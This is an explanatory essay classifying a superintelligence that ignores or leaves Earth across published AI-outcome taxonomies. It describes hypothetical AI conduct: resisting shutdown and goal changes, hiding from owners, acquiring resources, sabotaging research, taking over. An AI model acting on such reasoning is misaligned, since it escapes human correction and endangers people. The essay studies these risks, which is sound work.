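# Superintelligence that ignores or leaves humanity: how to classify the outcome and whether to treat it as a risk

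## The scenario and the concepts needed to discuss it

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Debate about what such a system would do usually focuses on whether it would serve people or destroy them. A smaller body of writing considers a third outcome, in which the system pursues its own goals, mostly elsewhere and often in space, and leaves human affairs alone.

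In one version of the scenario, a company trains a system to design laboratory equipment, and within a year the system is far more capable than the engineers who built it. It harms no one. It earns money through ordinary contracts, pays for a few rocket launches and lands a small factory on an asteroid, where the factory uses rock and sunlight to make computers and more factories. The system answers messages from Earth for some time, then stops. Astronomers can see that part of the asteroid belt is getting warmer, but nobody ever finds out what the work there is for.

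This system is misaligned, which means only that its goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. An aligned system has goals that include what they want, and acts on their behalf. Misalignment does not by itself imply harm, and the scenario so far includes none. But the scenario does not specify why the system left, whether it will want anything from Earth later, or whether it is avoiding people on purpose or has had no reason to affect them.

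### Not caring, not interfering, leaving

Three claims about the system in this scenario are easy to conflate: that it does not care about humans, that it does not interfere with them, and that it has left them. The first concerns its goals, the second its effects, and the third its location. Any of them can be true without the other two.

An indifferent system gives human welfare no weight, for or against, in its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, compares such a system to people who flatten an anthill while building a motorway, though they have nothing against ants. Hunters likewise wiped out the sea mink although, as Eden points out, nobody had set out to exterminate it. The road builders are indifferent to the ants, but they still interfere with them completely and have not left the area.

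A system can also avoid interfering because it cares about people. Suppose its makers give it a strong concern for human self-government, and it concludes that the best thing it can do for people is to keep out of their decisions. It stays in its data centre in Nevada, turns down every request and changes nothing outside the building.

Departing systems, which move their activity away from Earth, need not be indifferent to humans or hands-off. The best example is in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected fully automated companies to put their research divisions on asteroids, mainly because voters would tax large and dangerous plants on Earth. These divisions would radio product designs home and get market feedback in return. They would work for customers on Earth under built-in laws that protect human rights, and their companies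 would study human psychology closely enough to steer those customers "like adults redirecting toddlers."

Writers use the word "indifference" for different things. Eden uses it for the source of the danger. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne), a philosophical taxonomy of the ways humanity might survive powerful AI, uses "AI indifference" for the least that survival requires. An indifferent system in this sense has no goal of destroying humanity, even as a means to another goal. It might care only about obscure mathematics, which it can study without dealing with people, or about exploring space, in which case it leaves humanity behind on Earth.

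The two usages are compatible if we distinguish a system's final goals from its means. A system can give human welfare no weight and still decide to get rid of people because they are in the way. Its final goals are indifferent to people, but it is also hostile, because a hostile system sets out to harm or subdue people, whether as an end or as a means. Cappelen and colleagues would not call this system indifferent, while Eden would say it is exactly what to worry about. From here on, "indifferent" refers only to final goals, and whether an indifferent system would leave people alone remains an open question.

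### Why such a system is conceivable

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis answers the objection that a superintelligence would come to see that human lives matter. By intelligence, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this skill does not determine the ends. One can imagine a highly intelligent AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

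The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If that is right, a system could learn every fact about human suffering and remain unmoved. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, though. Even if there are moral facts that motivate whoever fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning is the ability that makes a superintelligence powerful.

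Bostrom acknowledges that the thesis has limits. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. More important for the asteroid story, the thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. It equally allows a system that wants only to rearrange asteroids, one that wants to look after people, and one that wants them dead.

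*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation between intelligence and goals. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence comes with values already in it. On this view, scenarios that attach vast intelligence to an arbitrary goal are highly unrealistic. The argument seems right about animals, but it is less clear how much it weakens the asteroid story. Bostrom's claim covers every possible agent, including those that no evolutionary process produced. Also, values that grow out of a creature's own needs, such as a frog's, don't automatically favour other creatures, such as humans.

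A more practical worry is that nobody draws a system's goals at random. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the big AI laboratories want to sell AI workers, and that an effective AI worker has to be committed to the success of the company that employs it. Companies conflict with one another, often over things that only one of them can have. Training systems to have this commitment would therefore tend to involve them deeply in human conflicts, and they would take sides. The detached mathematician is still possible, but it would be an odd thing for a laboratory to create on purpose.

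### Why it might not leave people alone

We can guess some of what a system will do even without knowing its final goal. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would make many different final goals more likely to be achieved in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

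The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued along these lines in 2008, starting from microeconomics. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) condenses his argument into four sub-goals: becoming more efficient, protecting the system's goal from alteration, acquiring resources, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. Nobody has to program these in. The system that calculates pi, for example, produces no more digits if someone switches it off. It also produces no more digits if someone rewrites its goal so that it composes music, so its present goal gives it nearly as much reason to prevent the rewriting as to prevent the shutdown. With twice the computers, it produces digits faster. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, uses the same example because pi never ends: even this harmless-looking system has a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and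 eliminate potential threats.

Bostrom adds that a program can copy itself or change machines, so it need not care much about the survival of any particular copy. It has reason to protect its goal instead. The engineers in the story could seize every computer the system left on Earth, and it would have no cause to resist as long as a copy with the same goal was safe among the asteroids.

The same reasoning applies to the system after it has left. It still wants energy and matter for its project, whatever that is, and Earth contains both. It also has reason to consider humans, who may try to regain control of it or build another superintelligence with different goals that competes for the same asteroids. Cappelen and colleagues identify these two sources of conflict, scarce resources and control, and argue that both arise even for a system whose final goals have nothing to do with humans.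 On this reasoning, the system has a motive to go to space, where most of the energy and matter is, but no motive to leave Earth alone.

Two recent philosophical papers argue that this argument is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that neither the informal defences nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish a version that is strong enough. In the asteroid case, it is close to a truism that more matter would be useful to the system, but the claim that it would therefore take Earth apart, with a whole solar system in reach, is much stronger and needs its own argument.

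Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a milder view. Using an abstract decision-theoretic framework, he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Predicting that an agent will choose the more powerful option requires ranking its options by power, which is often impossible without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a fleet of solar collectors near the Sun gives an agent more power than a foothold on Earth depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney finds that the idea better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The system in the story may well be such an agent. If it can industrialise the asteroid belt and nobody can stop it, it is close to being a singleton, a single agent that holds effectively all power.

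So the story survives as a possibility, and the convergence argument puts it under real but disputed pressure.

### Degrees of harm

To ask whether the outcome is dangerous, one needs to know what would count as harm, and there is a good deal of ground between "everyone dies" and "nothing happens." Looking ahead a few thousand years, Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four degrees:

- Extinction: human life ends completely.
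- Near-extinction: the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years.
- Loss of autonomy: AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
- Loss of control: AI systems hold political control over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

They count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive, and use "existential risk" for the risk of any of these. Loss of control alone does not count, so they would say humanity survived in a world where machines run the government and people otherwise flourish. They invite readers to substitute their own terms, noting that the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability. Another common term, "disempowerment", means that people live but no longer decide the course of the world. It can describe either loss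 of control or loss of autonomy.

The asteroid story as told involves none of the four. The system governs nobody, and people go on choosing as they did before.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. In the second case, everyone could still be alive, healthy and content. Eden quotes an early example from Bostrom, a "false utopia" that people might judge desirable even though things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

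The two ways of counting can give opposite results for the same future. If humanity collapsed to a few thousand people and fully recovered after many centuries, Cappelen and colleagues would call the collapse near-extinction and hence a failure to survive, but the loss would not be permanent, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. If the departed system instead kept the rest of the solar system for itself forever while people on Earth governed themselves in peace, it would be hard to find any of the four degrees of harm. Whether that outcome is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential lay beyond Earth, and people disagree about this for reasons that have little to do with AI.

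### Earlier versions of the idea

The scenario appeared first in fiction. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973, in a collection of prefaces to imaginary books, and a longer version in 1981, according to the Italian magazine Doppiozero. Golem is an American supercomputer that was built for war but turned out to be useless for it. It takes up philosophy instead and lectures to human audiences until its "inexplicable departure from the human world," as the *Golem XIV* page on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, puts it. A sister machine, Honest Annie, gives no lectures and stops communicating with her creators altogether, according to a 2021 review on the book site Cannonball Read. Both machines lose interest in humanity without being hostile to it, and the people left behind cannot explain why.

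Twenty years later, Moravec proposed a mechanism. Some of his asteroid laboratories stop working for Earth because their parent companies go bankrupt, and the space divisions carry on alone, far from taxes and customers. Their built-in laws seldom apply out there, and they weaken as the divisions redesign themselves without voters to direct the changes. Moravec calls the results "Exes," a term that also covers humans who give up their legal status and their right to live on Earth to turn themselves into machines. In this account, systems that began as obedient become indifferent through neglect, without anyone deciding that they should.

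Moravec did not expect the peace to last. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with him for Wired, he describes the orphaned divisions as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." They compete, convert the local material into machinery, capture the available sunlight, and then expand back towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he says, though he predicts that the takeover will be quick and painless and that the machines will be interested enough in their ancestors to recreate them in simulation. In a mailing-list message, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) read Moravec as predicting "temporary stability," with the AIs in space leaving Earth alone while their abilities matured. Finney contrasted this with the view of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expected war much sooner because people opposed to superintelligence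 would chase its builders into space. Both forecasts are among the earliest detailed accounts of departure, and both end badly for at least some of the humans in them.

The version that circulates most easily has no mechanism. Gizmodo's 2013 list *7 Totally Unexpected Outcomes That Could Follow the Singularity* includes one in which the new superintelligence "simply packs up and leaves," like the dolphins in Douglas Adams's novels. The system would have to conclude, "for whatever reason," that dealing with humans was not worth the trouble. In a later entry, the system hardly travels at all. It withdraws into an extremely small and dense region of space and carries on its business there, with about as much interest in talking to people as people have in talking to a plant.

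Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratories developed a type of neural network widely used in phones and translation services in the 2010s, is the best-known scientist to predict outright that AIs will leave. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he argued that most AIs would be drawn to space because the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and because space, though hostile to humans, is friendly to suitable robots. Their self-replicating factories would spread from the asteroid belt through the galaxy. Some AIs would stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it. In an interview that year, quoted by Axios (2017), he said that AIs will "march out to where the resources are."

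Schmidhuber was reassuring about what this means for people. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicted that the machines would emigrate and have very little to do with humans. People are much smarter than frogs, he said, and there are still plenty of frogs. He reasoned that one should fear those who share one's goals, which is why man is the worst enemy of man, whereas AIs will mostly be interested in other AIs. The convergence argument challenges this reasoning, because two agents with nothing in common in their final goals can still need the same energy. Schmidhuber had come close to that point in the earlier *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he argued that physics and the supply of resources will decide which AIs multiply and dominate, and that attempts to ensure that all of them are friendly "seem doomed." If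 competition selects the winners, a preference for leaving Earth alone will survive only if it doesn't put the AIs that hold it at a disadvantage. In the 2017 interview, he also granted that humans have accidentally exterminated a great many species, including some they never knew existed.

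## How published lists of AI outcomes classify the case

Published lists of AI outcomes differ in how they classify the asteroid story. One places it among the catastrophes, another among the ways humanity survives, and several have no entry for it. The lists sort futures by different criteria, so their classifications could differ even without any disagreement about what the system does.

### A catastrophe in one list, a survival story in another

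In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger list several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe and sort them along two axes. The first is the AI's power, which rises from today's narrow systems through "young AI", slightly above human level and still fighting for its survival, to "mature AI", which has taken over the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy. The second is agency, meaning whose decisions or mistakes cause the catastrophe. The source could be a careless programmer, a terrorist, a company taking risks for profit, the AI itself, or the relationship between an AI and its makers. The AI's power gives a rough idea of how much time people have to prepare, and agency shows where to aim prevention.

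The case has its own short section, "AI ignores humanity", under the risks from a non-aligned singleton. In this scenario, the AI takes power over the Earth without exterminating people, then moves its activity elsewhere, probably into space. It would probably leave behind an "AI nanny" to stop people from building another AI or space weapons.

In the summary table, the example for this combination of power and agency is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence that uses people as raw material for paperclips. The two axes don't cover what a system does to people, so a superintelligence that leaves gets the same classification. Both systems are singletons whose makers failed to give them human values.

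Classifying a departure as a catastrophe fits poorly with the scope that Turchin and Denkenberger set. They define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, and they explicitly exclude the wider class of existential risks, which includes drastic damage to humanity's potential. Yet they grant that a departure would at first look like that kind of damage, since people would lose a bright cosmic future but go on living much as they do now. A departure that went no further would fall outside their definition. They include it because they expect further dangers to follow, such as a shell of solar collectors that shades the Earth. A reader who doubts that forecast has little reason to accept the classification.

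Sorting by power also divides a single system's history into stages. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a paperclip maximizer and a truly benevolent AI would behave in almost the same way in the young stage, because neither would yet have the time or resources to pursue its final goal. Both would be hiding from their owners and trying to prevent rivals, possibly by brutal means. A system that eventually leaves in peace has to get through this stage first. Leaving the stage out of the asteroid story means assuming that the most dangerous years went well.

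Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity might still be here in a few thousand years. They take an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Either premise can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- Technical Plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
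- Cultural Plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The four work like slices in the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and disaster happens only when there is a way through all four. A system that leaves for space has already passed through both plateau slices, because it exists and is extremely powerful. The Alignment slice stops the disaster, so Oversight is not needed.

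Suppose an AI system lands on an asteroid and never returns. Turchin and Denkenberger would note that its makers had failed to give it human values, while Cappelen and colleagues would note that people were still alive. Both observations would be correct, but neither would help the other group predict what the system would do next.

### How far the word "alignment" stretches

The Alignment story requires much less than alignment in the usual sense. Cappelen and colleagues count a system as "aligned" (their quotation marks) if it has no desire to destroy people, either as an end or as a means, even if it has no desire to serve them. They call this minimum AI indifference, and the detached mathematician and the space explorer both meet it.

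The Alignment story also includes futures in which AI systems seize the Earth and let people flourish within limits, in something like a wildlife refuge, and futures in which people worship the AI and it tolerates them. It even includes the asteroid story with the roles reversed, where the AI keeps the Earth and people escape to Mars or live on spaceships that forever flee its growing territory. This last case counts as Alignment only if the AI is content to leave people some region of space.

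The definition is stretched partly by a change in its wording. In their introduction, Cappelen and colleagues write that the AI systems' goals *prevent* them from destroying humanity, but later they write that destroying humanity would not *promote* those goals. A system that values human life has a goal that prevents it from killing people, but a system that calculates pi has no such goal, and at most it would currently gain nothing by killing them.

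AI indifference fits only the weaker wording, and whether a system meets that wording depends on its circumstances as well as its goals. The asteroid system might spare the Earth because rockets are cheap and mining the belt is easier than fighting a war. If launches cost a thousand times more, the same system might stay and fight. It would count as aligned in the first case and misaligned in the second, even though its code was the same.

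Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word loosely. They concede that on some definitions the wildlife refuge isn't full survival, because people there may have little autonomy. An escape that left the human population drastically reduced for thousands of years would fail their own test. They have only four categories for every way humanity could survive, so they apply the other categories loosely too. For example, they classify a standoff in which several misaligned AIs are too occupied with one another to destroy humanity as Oversight, even though no one is overseeing the AIs.

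Classifying a superintelligence that leaves as aligned does little harm to an estimate of how likely people are to survive, because the estimate doesn't depend on whether the AI is friendly or has gone away. The label can mislead when it is used for other purposes. A laboratory whose superintelligence had left would be unlikely to announce that alignment had succeeded, and someone who hears that a superintelligence "turned out aligned" will expect it to cure diseases, or at least to respond to people.

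The classification also affects what people should do. If the fault lies in how an AI relates to its makers, as in Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme, the remedy is better safety research, so that nobody builds a system with such goals. Cappelen and colleagues also recommend alignment research, but their Alignment story leads them to suggest treating AI systems as partners, giving them rights and investing in the space industry as well, so that humans and AIs have fewer resources to fight over. Cheaper access to space would make it easier for a misaligned system to leave, which helps only if leaving is better than what it would otherwise do. Cappelen and colleagues don't expect indifference to last, since laboratories would go back to working on systems they could exploit.

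### When the question is who meant to kill

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies only omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans. Its decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from intentional ones, then sorts the intentional ones by whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI intended to kill. The five categories are exhaustive, and assigning each event to the first category it fits makes them mutually exclusive.

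The asteroid system kills nobody, so the tree does not include it. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately keep the scope narrow. They also leave out extinction through infertility or declining birth rates, because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent. The tree is exhaustive only for omnicides, so a planner who used it as a complete list of bad AI outcomes would miss both the system's departure and a slow population decline afterward.

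The tree is useful when the departure later turns deadly, because it separates outcomes that Turchin and Denkenberger group under one heading. If the system's collectors block so much sunlight that harvests fail, but it never meant anyone to die, the result is an unintentional omnicide. If people fire on the collectors and the system sterilises the Earth in response, the result is an intentional omnicide by an AI. The system has the same final goals in both cases, but only in the second does it kill people as a means to them.

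Critch and Tsimerman interpret intent broadly. They follow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which deaths caused as collateral damage in a murder also count as murders. If an AI system meant to kill only the crew of one missile base but killed almost everyone as a result, they would count the whole event as intentional.

Their worked examples show how small the difference between unintentional and intentional omnicide can be. In the unintentional example, solar panels are more profitable than crops, so a machine economy covers the farmland with them, and most of the remaining people starve. In the intentional one, the AI systems that run the world end up harvesting the biosphere, including people, for building material and fuel. In both, the machines take resources and have no use for the people. The difference is that the panels could have been installed just as well if nobody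 had lived there, whereas harvesting people requires killing them. A departed system that builds solar collectors in orbit is closer to the farmland case, since the collectors would block sunlight from the crops instead of covering the soil.

### Tegmark's twelve futures

The best-known list comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, whose *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve "aftermath scenarios" for a world after AI has reached or could have reached superintelligence. Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, summarizes each in a line or two, which makes it easy to look for one in which the AI leaves.

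In four of the twelve, nobody builds a superintelligence:

- Egalitarian Utopia: people abolish property and live on a guaranteed income.
- 1984: a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research.
- Reversion: society goes back to living without modern technology, in the style of the Amish.
- Self-destruction: humanity drives itself extinct by other means first.

In two more outcomes, AIs replace humans. The Conquerors get rid of people because they see them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. The Descendants give people a graceful exit and leave them feeling like proud parents.

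In the remaining six, people live alongside a superintelligence:

- Libertarian Utopia: property rights keep the peace between humans and machines.
- Benevolent Dictator: an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve.
- Protector God: an AI secretly steers events to make people happy.
- Enslaved God: humans confine an AI and put it to work.
- Zookeeper: an AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals.
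- Gatekeeper: an AI interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence.

None of Tegmark's twelve scenarios has an AI that leaves. The closest is the Gatekeeper, an AI he describes as "completely indifferent" to what people do so long as they don't create another superintelligence. It would not stop them from causing great suffering or even going extinct. To prevent another superintelligence, it would first spread ideas praising human self-determination. If researchers carried on anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps with nanotechnology that erased their progress from their computers and their memories.

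The Gatekeeper differs from the asteroid system in two ways. It is aligned with its makers, because it does the job they built it for, even though its goals don't include their welfare. A system can therefore be indifferent to people without being misaligned, although the asteroid system is both. The Gatekeeper also has no reason to leave, because its only project is watching people.

The Gatekeeper is therefore more like something a departing system might leave behind than like the departing system itself. The AI nanny in Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario has nearly the same task. But the Gatekeeper interferes as little as necessary because its makers gave it that goal, and a nanny working for a departed system would have no such instruction. Its goals would give it no reason to avoid wrecking every chip factory on Earth if that were simpler than watching every laboratory.

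Tegmark doesn't settle whether a Gatekeeper would be good. Supporters could argue that it leaves humanity in charge of its own future and protects it from worse superintelligences. Critics could reply that it permanently limits what humanity can become. If spreading life through the cosmos requires a superintelligence, people might stay trapped in the Solar System forever. Turchin and Denkenberger see the same loss in the first phase of a departure.

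The Protector God would be hard to classify in practice, because an AI that secretly looks after people could look much the same to them as one that has left. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it lets some preventable suffering happen to avoid revealing itself.

In Tegmark's list, every outcome that includes both superintelligence and people describes a relationship between them: ruler and subject, slave and master, keeper and animal, or child and parent. The other outcomes lack superintelligence or people. The list has no category for a future in which both exist but have nothing to do with each other.

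*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) reuses these scenarios to discuss how a sentient artificial superintelligence (ASI) might judge humanity. An appendix condenses them into seven rows and rates each from the human point of view. The utopias and the protector god are rated "very good", the benevolent dictator and the descendants "good", the enslaved god "good or bad", the zookeeper "very bad" and the conqueror "horrible". The appendix omits the Gatekeeper, the scenario closest to a system that ignores people.

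The table has no row for a superintelligence that leaves, which is surprising given an argument in the same appendix. Van Belle argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to kill people for resources, since it could get energy and computing infrastructure elsewhere, and in the long run probably better ones in outer space. If that is right, leaving to get those resources should be one of the more likely outcomes.

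The AI's departure would be hard to rate because it would disappoint someone who had hoped for a cure for cancer but seem like a miracle to someone who had expected the conqueror scenario. Ratings also depend heavily on how one reads a scenario. Van Belle rates the descendants scenario "good" on the understanding that the AI looks after its human parents, while in Conn's summary the AIs replace them. The zookeeper, rated "very bad" here, appears in a chapter summary on Innovation Vista's website as a friendly AI that wants to coexist with people.

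Van Belle also assumes that a superintelligence will hold moral beliefs and act on them, and places such systems on a scale from altruistic to purely egoistic. The asteroid system would presumably fall at the egoistic end, along with systems that hoard power on Earth, although the difference between the two would matter a great deal to people living there.

### Counting agents, or asking separate questions

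Some schemes classify outcomes without regard to what happens to people. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023; Japanese original 2018) distinguishes four outcomes by how many powerful agents there are and whether one of them can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

In the singleton scenario, a single superintelligence becomes dominant. In the multipolar scenario, one could become dominant, but treaties or rivalry prevent this. In the ecosystem scenario, there are many interdependent AIs that nobody can switch off, and none of them can dominate. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions. A superintelligence would be a singleton whether it governed the Earth kindly, dismantled it or left it alone.

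Takahashi points out a constraint that the lists about people overlook. Distance slows an agent's responses, because no signal travels faster than light. An agent can station copies of itself in distant places to react on the spot, but there are also limits on how well it can keep the copies in agreement. A signal between the asteroid belt and the Earth takes very roughly ten minutes to half an hour each way. A system that moved everything to the belt would learn of a rival starting up in Nevada only after that delay, and its response would be delayed again on the way back. This gives it a reason to leave an agent behind even if it has no interest in people. Leaving nothing on Earth makes most sense for a system that has stopped worrying about what happens there.

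Another approach is to ask several questions about the same future instead of assigning it to one category: do people die, is the future bad, and have AI systems taken over? A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Takeover means that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to give them human values or much concern for helping. AI systems could take over without killing everyone, and life under them might not be terrible, although humanity would have lost control of its destiny. It also helps to distinguish deaths caused by AI from deaths soon afterwards from another cause, such as a more destructive war, in a period when AI has greatly accelerated technological change.

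Nobody dies in the asteroid story. The system meets half of the definition of takeover, since it neither shares human values nor cares about helping, but it doesn't govern anyone. The outcome would count as a takeover if the system left behind a nanny with a veto over human technology, and it might count as one if "the world" includes the rest of the Solar System. Whether the future is bad depends on the disputed value of a human future in space. Three separate answers are awkward to fit into a chart, but a single label such as "catastrophe" or "survival" wouldn't distinguish whether people die, whether the system takes over and whether the future is bad.

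### A category of its own

At least one list includes the case. *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list with some contributions from readers, divides futures by whether humanity builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), then divides those with AGI by what happens to people. It places "Far far away AI" among the futures in which people survive "and things are somewhat normal". In this future, the AGI finds that it can easily achieve its goals in a distant galaxy, so it leaves humanity as it is and intervenes only if people are about to build a competing AGI.

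The entry describes this AGI as "partly-aligned". Elsewhere, *60+ Possible Futures* uses the term for an AGI that mostly pursues its own objective but cares at least somewhat about humans and their values. If the term means the same here, the AGI isn't indifferent to humans, and its place among the happier futures depends on it caring a little about them.

The six entries for "unaligned" AGIs suggest how much that concern matters. Three end with everyone dead. In the other three, people survive in some form because the AGI exploits their labour or cares about keeping humans or human minds around "for some reason". One of these, "Zoo-keeper AI", is also close to a departing system, since it keeps a number of humans relatively undisturbed while it goes off to pursue its own business. The futures in which everyone dies include one where several competing AGIs mostly ignore humanity but eventually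 leave too few resources for humans to live on.

The clearest case of indifference without harm is "Transcendent AI", which readers suggested. It discovers unknown physics and uses resources that people don't need. The compiler first thought it was close enough to "Far far away AI", with another plane of physics as the faraway place, but the list now includes both. Separate entries make sense because people are safe from the transcendent system whatever it thinks of them. The asteroid system lacks even a little concern for people, has no access to unknown physics, and would use ordinary matter and sunlight. The list has more than sixty futures, but none with exactly this combination.

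A separate category would help keep the case from being overlooked. Turchin and Denkenberger complain of "orphaned" risks, which appear somewhere in the literature but drop out of current discussion because other risks are more fashionable or because groups of researchers are in conflict. Departure is a good candidate because people who worry about extinction tend to treat it as a delay, while others may take it as good news. A separate entry would let researchers estimate its probability and plan for it. For example, they could ask what hospitals and power grids would do if the system running them left, a question that hardly comes up under "paperclip maximizer" or "alignment".

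The drawback of the category "the AI leaves" is that it groups systems by where they go, even though they go to space for very different reasons. It would include a system that leaves out of respect for human self-government, Moravec's orphaned research divisions that later expand back towards the Earth, and a system that leaves after conquering humanity, disarming everyone and putting a nanny AI in charge.

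Departure is also an event, while most entries in these lists are end states. A departure that ends with a darkened Earth belongs under both "the AI leaves" and "extinction", so anyone who adds up the probabilities will count it twice. Filing departure under "somewhat normal" avoids the double counting only by assuming that nothing goes wrong later. A list can avoid the problem by using separate columns for how a future begins and how it ends. Departure would go in the first column, and the second could hold anything from extinction to ordinary life.

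The table below takes the asteroid story as told, with no later harm to anyone on Earth.

| Scheme | Sorting rule | Where the case falls | What the scheme cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | The AI's power, and whose agency causes the catastrophe | "AI ignores humanity", under risks from a non-aligned singleton | A departure that never becomes a catastrophe |
| Cappelen and colleagues | What keeps humanity alive | Alignment, as a form of AI indifference | The difference between an AI that helps and one that has gone |
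| Critch and Tsimerman | Whether anyone intended to kill, and who | Outside the scheme | Any harm that leaves most people alive |
| Tegmark | The relationship between people and AI | No entry; the Gatekeeper is nearest | An AI that has no dealings with people |
| Van Belle | How good the outcome is for people | No row, and the Gatekeeper is missing | People whom a superintelligence neither helps nor harms |
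| Takahashi | How many powerful agents there are, and whether one can dominate | Singleton, if no rival can check it | How the agents treat people |
| Separate questions | Whether people die, whether the future is bad, whether AI has taken over | No deaths, a doubtful takeover, and an open verdict on the future | Why the system spared people |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | Whether humanity builds AGI, then what becomes of people | Nearest to "Far far away AI", under survival | A departure that begins peacefully and ends badly |

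## Questions for classifying a particular scenario

A scenario is easier to classify if one asks a few fixed questions about it before choosing a label. Each published scheme sorts futures by one or two features, such as the AI's power or whether anyone meant to kill. The five questions below are a synthesis of those schemes, none of which includes them all:

1. What weight does the system give to people: positive, none or negative?
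2. Does it hold decisive power over them?
3. Does it use what they need to live?
4. Does it restrict what they may do, such as building another AI or going to space?
5. How much of the wider universe does it claim?

The order of the questions matters because the answers about weight and power affect how much we can rely on the other answers. A powerful system that gives people no weight may leave their farmland alone, but only as long as that suits its plans.

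### Why each question matters

Weight here means weight in the system's final goals. Suppose a system has two plans that would serve its project equally well, and one of them would kill everyone on Earth. If the system gives people positive weight, it chooses the other plan. If it gives them negative weight, it chooses the deadly one, and if it gives them none, it has no preference between them. Real choices are rarely this simple, but the example shows that zero weight gives people little protection. A positive weight can also be very small, since a preference strong enough to break a tie may not be strong enough to make the system give up one asteroid.

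Even if a superintelligence gives positive weight to humans, the outcome may be bad for them. In a reply quoted under *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of ..."*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably get distorted, and that it would like something else more than the people alive now. A full answer therefore specifies whether the system values people's survival, their happiness, their self-government, or some altered version of people.

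*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that asking whether AI will hate humanity does little to show how harm would come about. This is a good reason to ask about more than motive, but how much weight a system gives to people still matters when circumstances change. If its solar collectors start to ruin harvests, that weight determines whether the system has any reason of its own to move the collectors.

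A system has decisive power if it could override any human decision and people couldn't stop it, even if it never does so. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to respect the interests of those affected, as they themselves see them. A kind master who never gives an order still dominates, so Sparrow concludes that people would be the pets of even a friendly superintelligence. Citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government, and he sees no equivalent check on a superintelligence. This suggests asking, as a practical test, whether people could make the system stop doing something they objected to.

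Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether this argument proves too much, because God would dominate people in the same way, even if God has never intervened in the world and perhaps never will. Anyone who thinks God is relevantly similar to a superintelligence should therefore either want God not to exist or reject one of the premises of Sparrow's argument. Luck and Sparrow disagree about how bad it is to live under such power, but someone classifying a scenario can record that the power exists without settling this disagreement.

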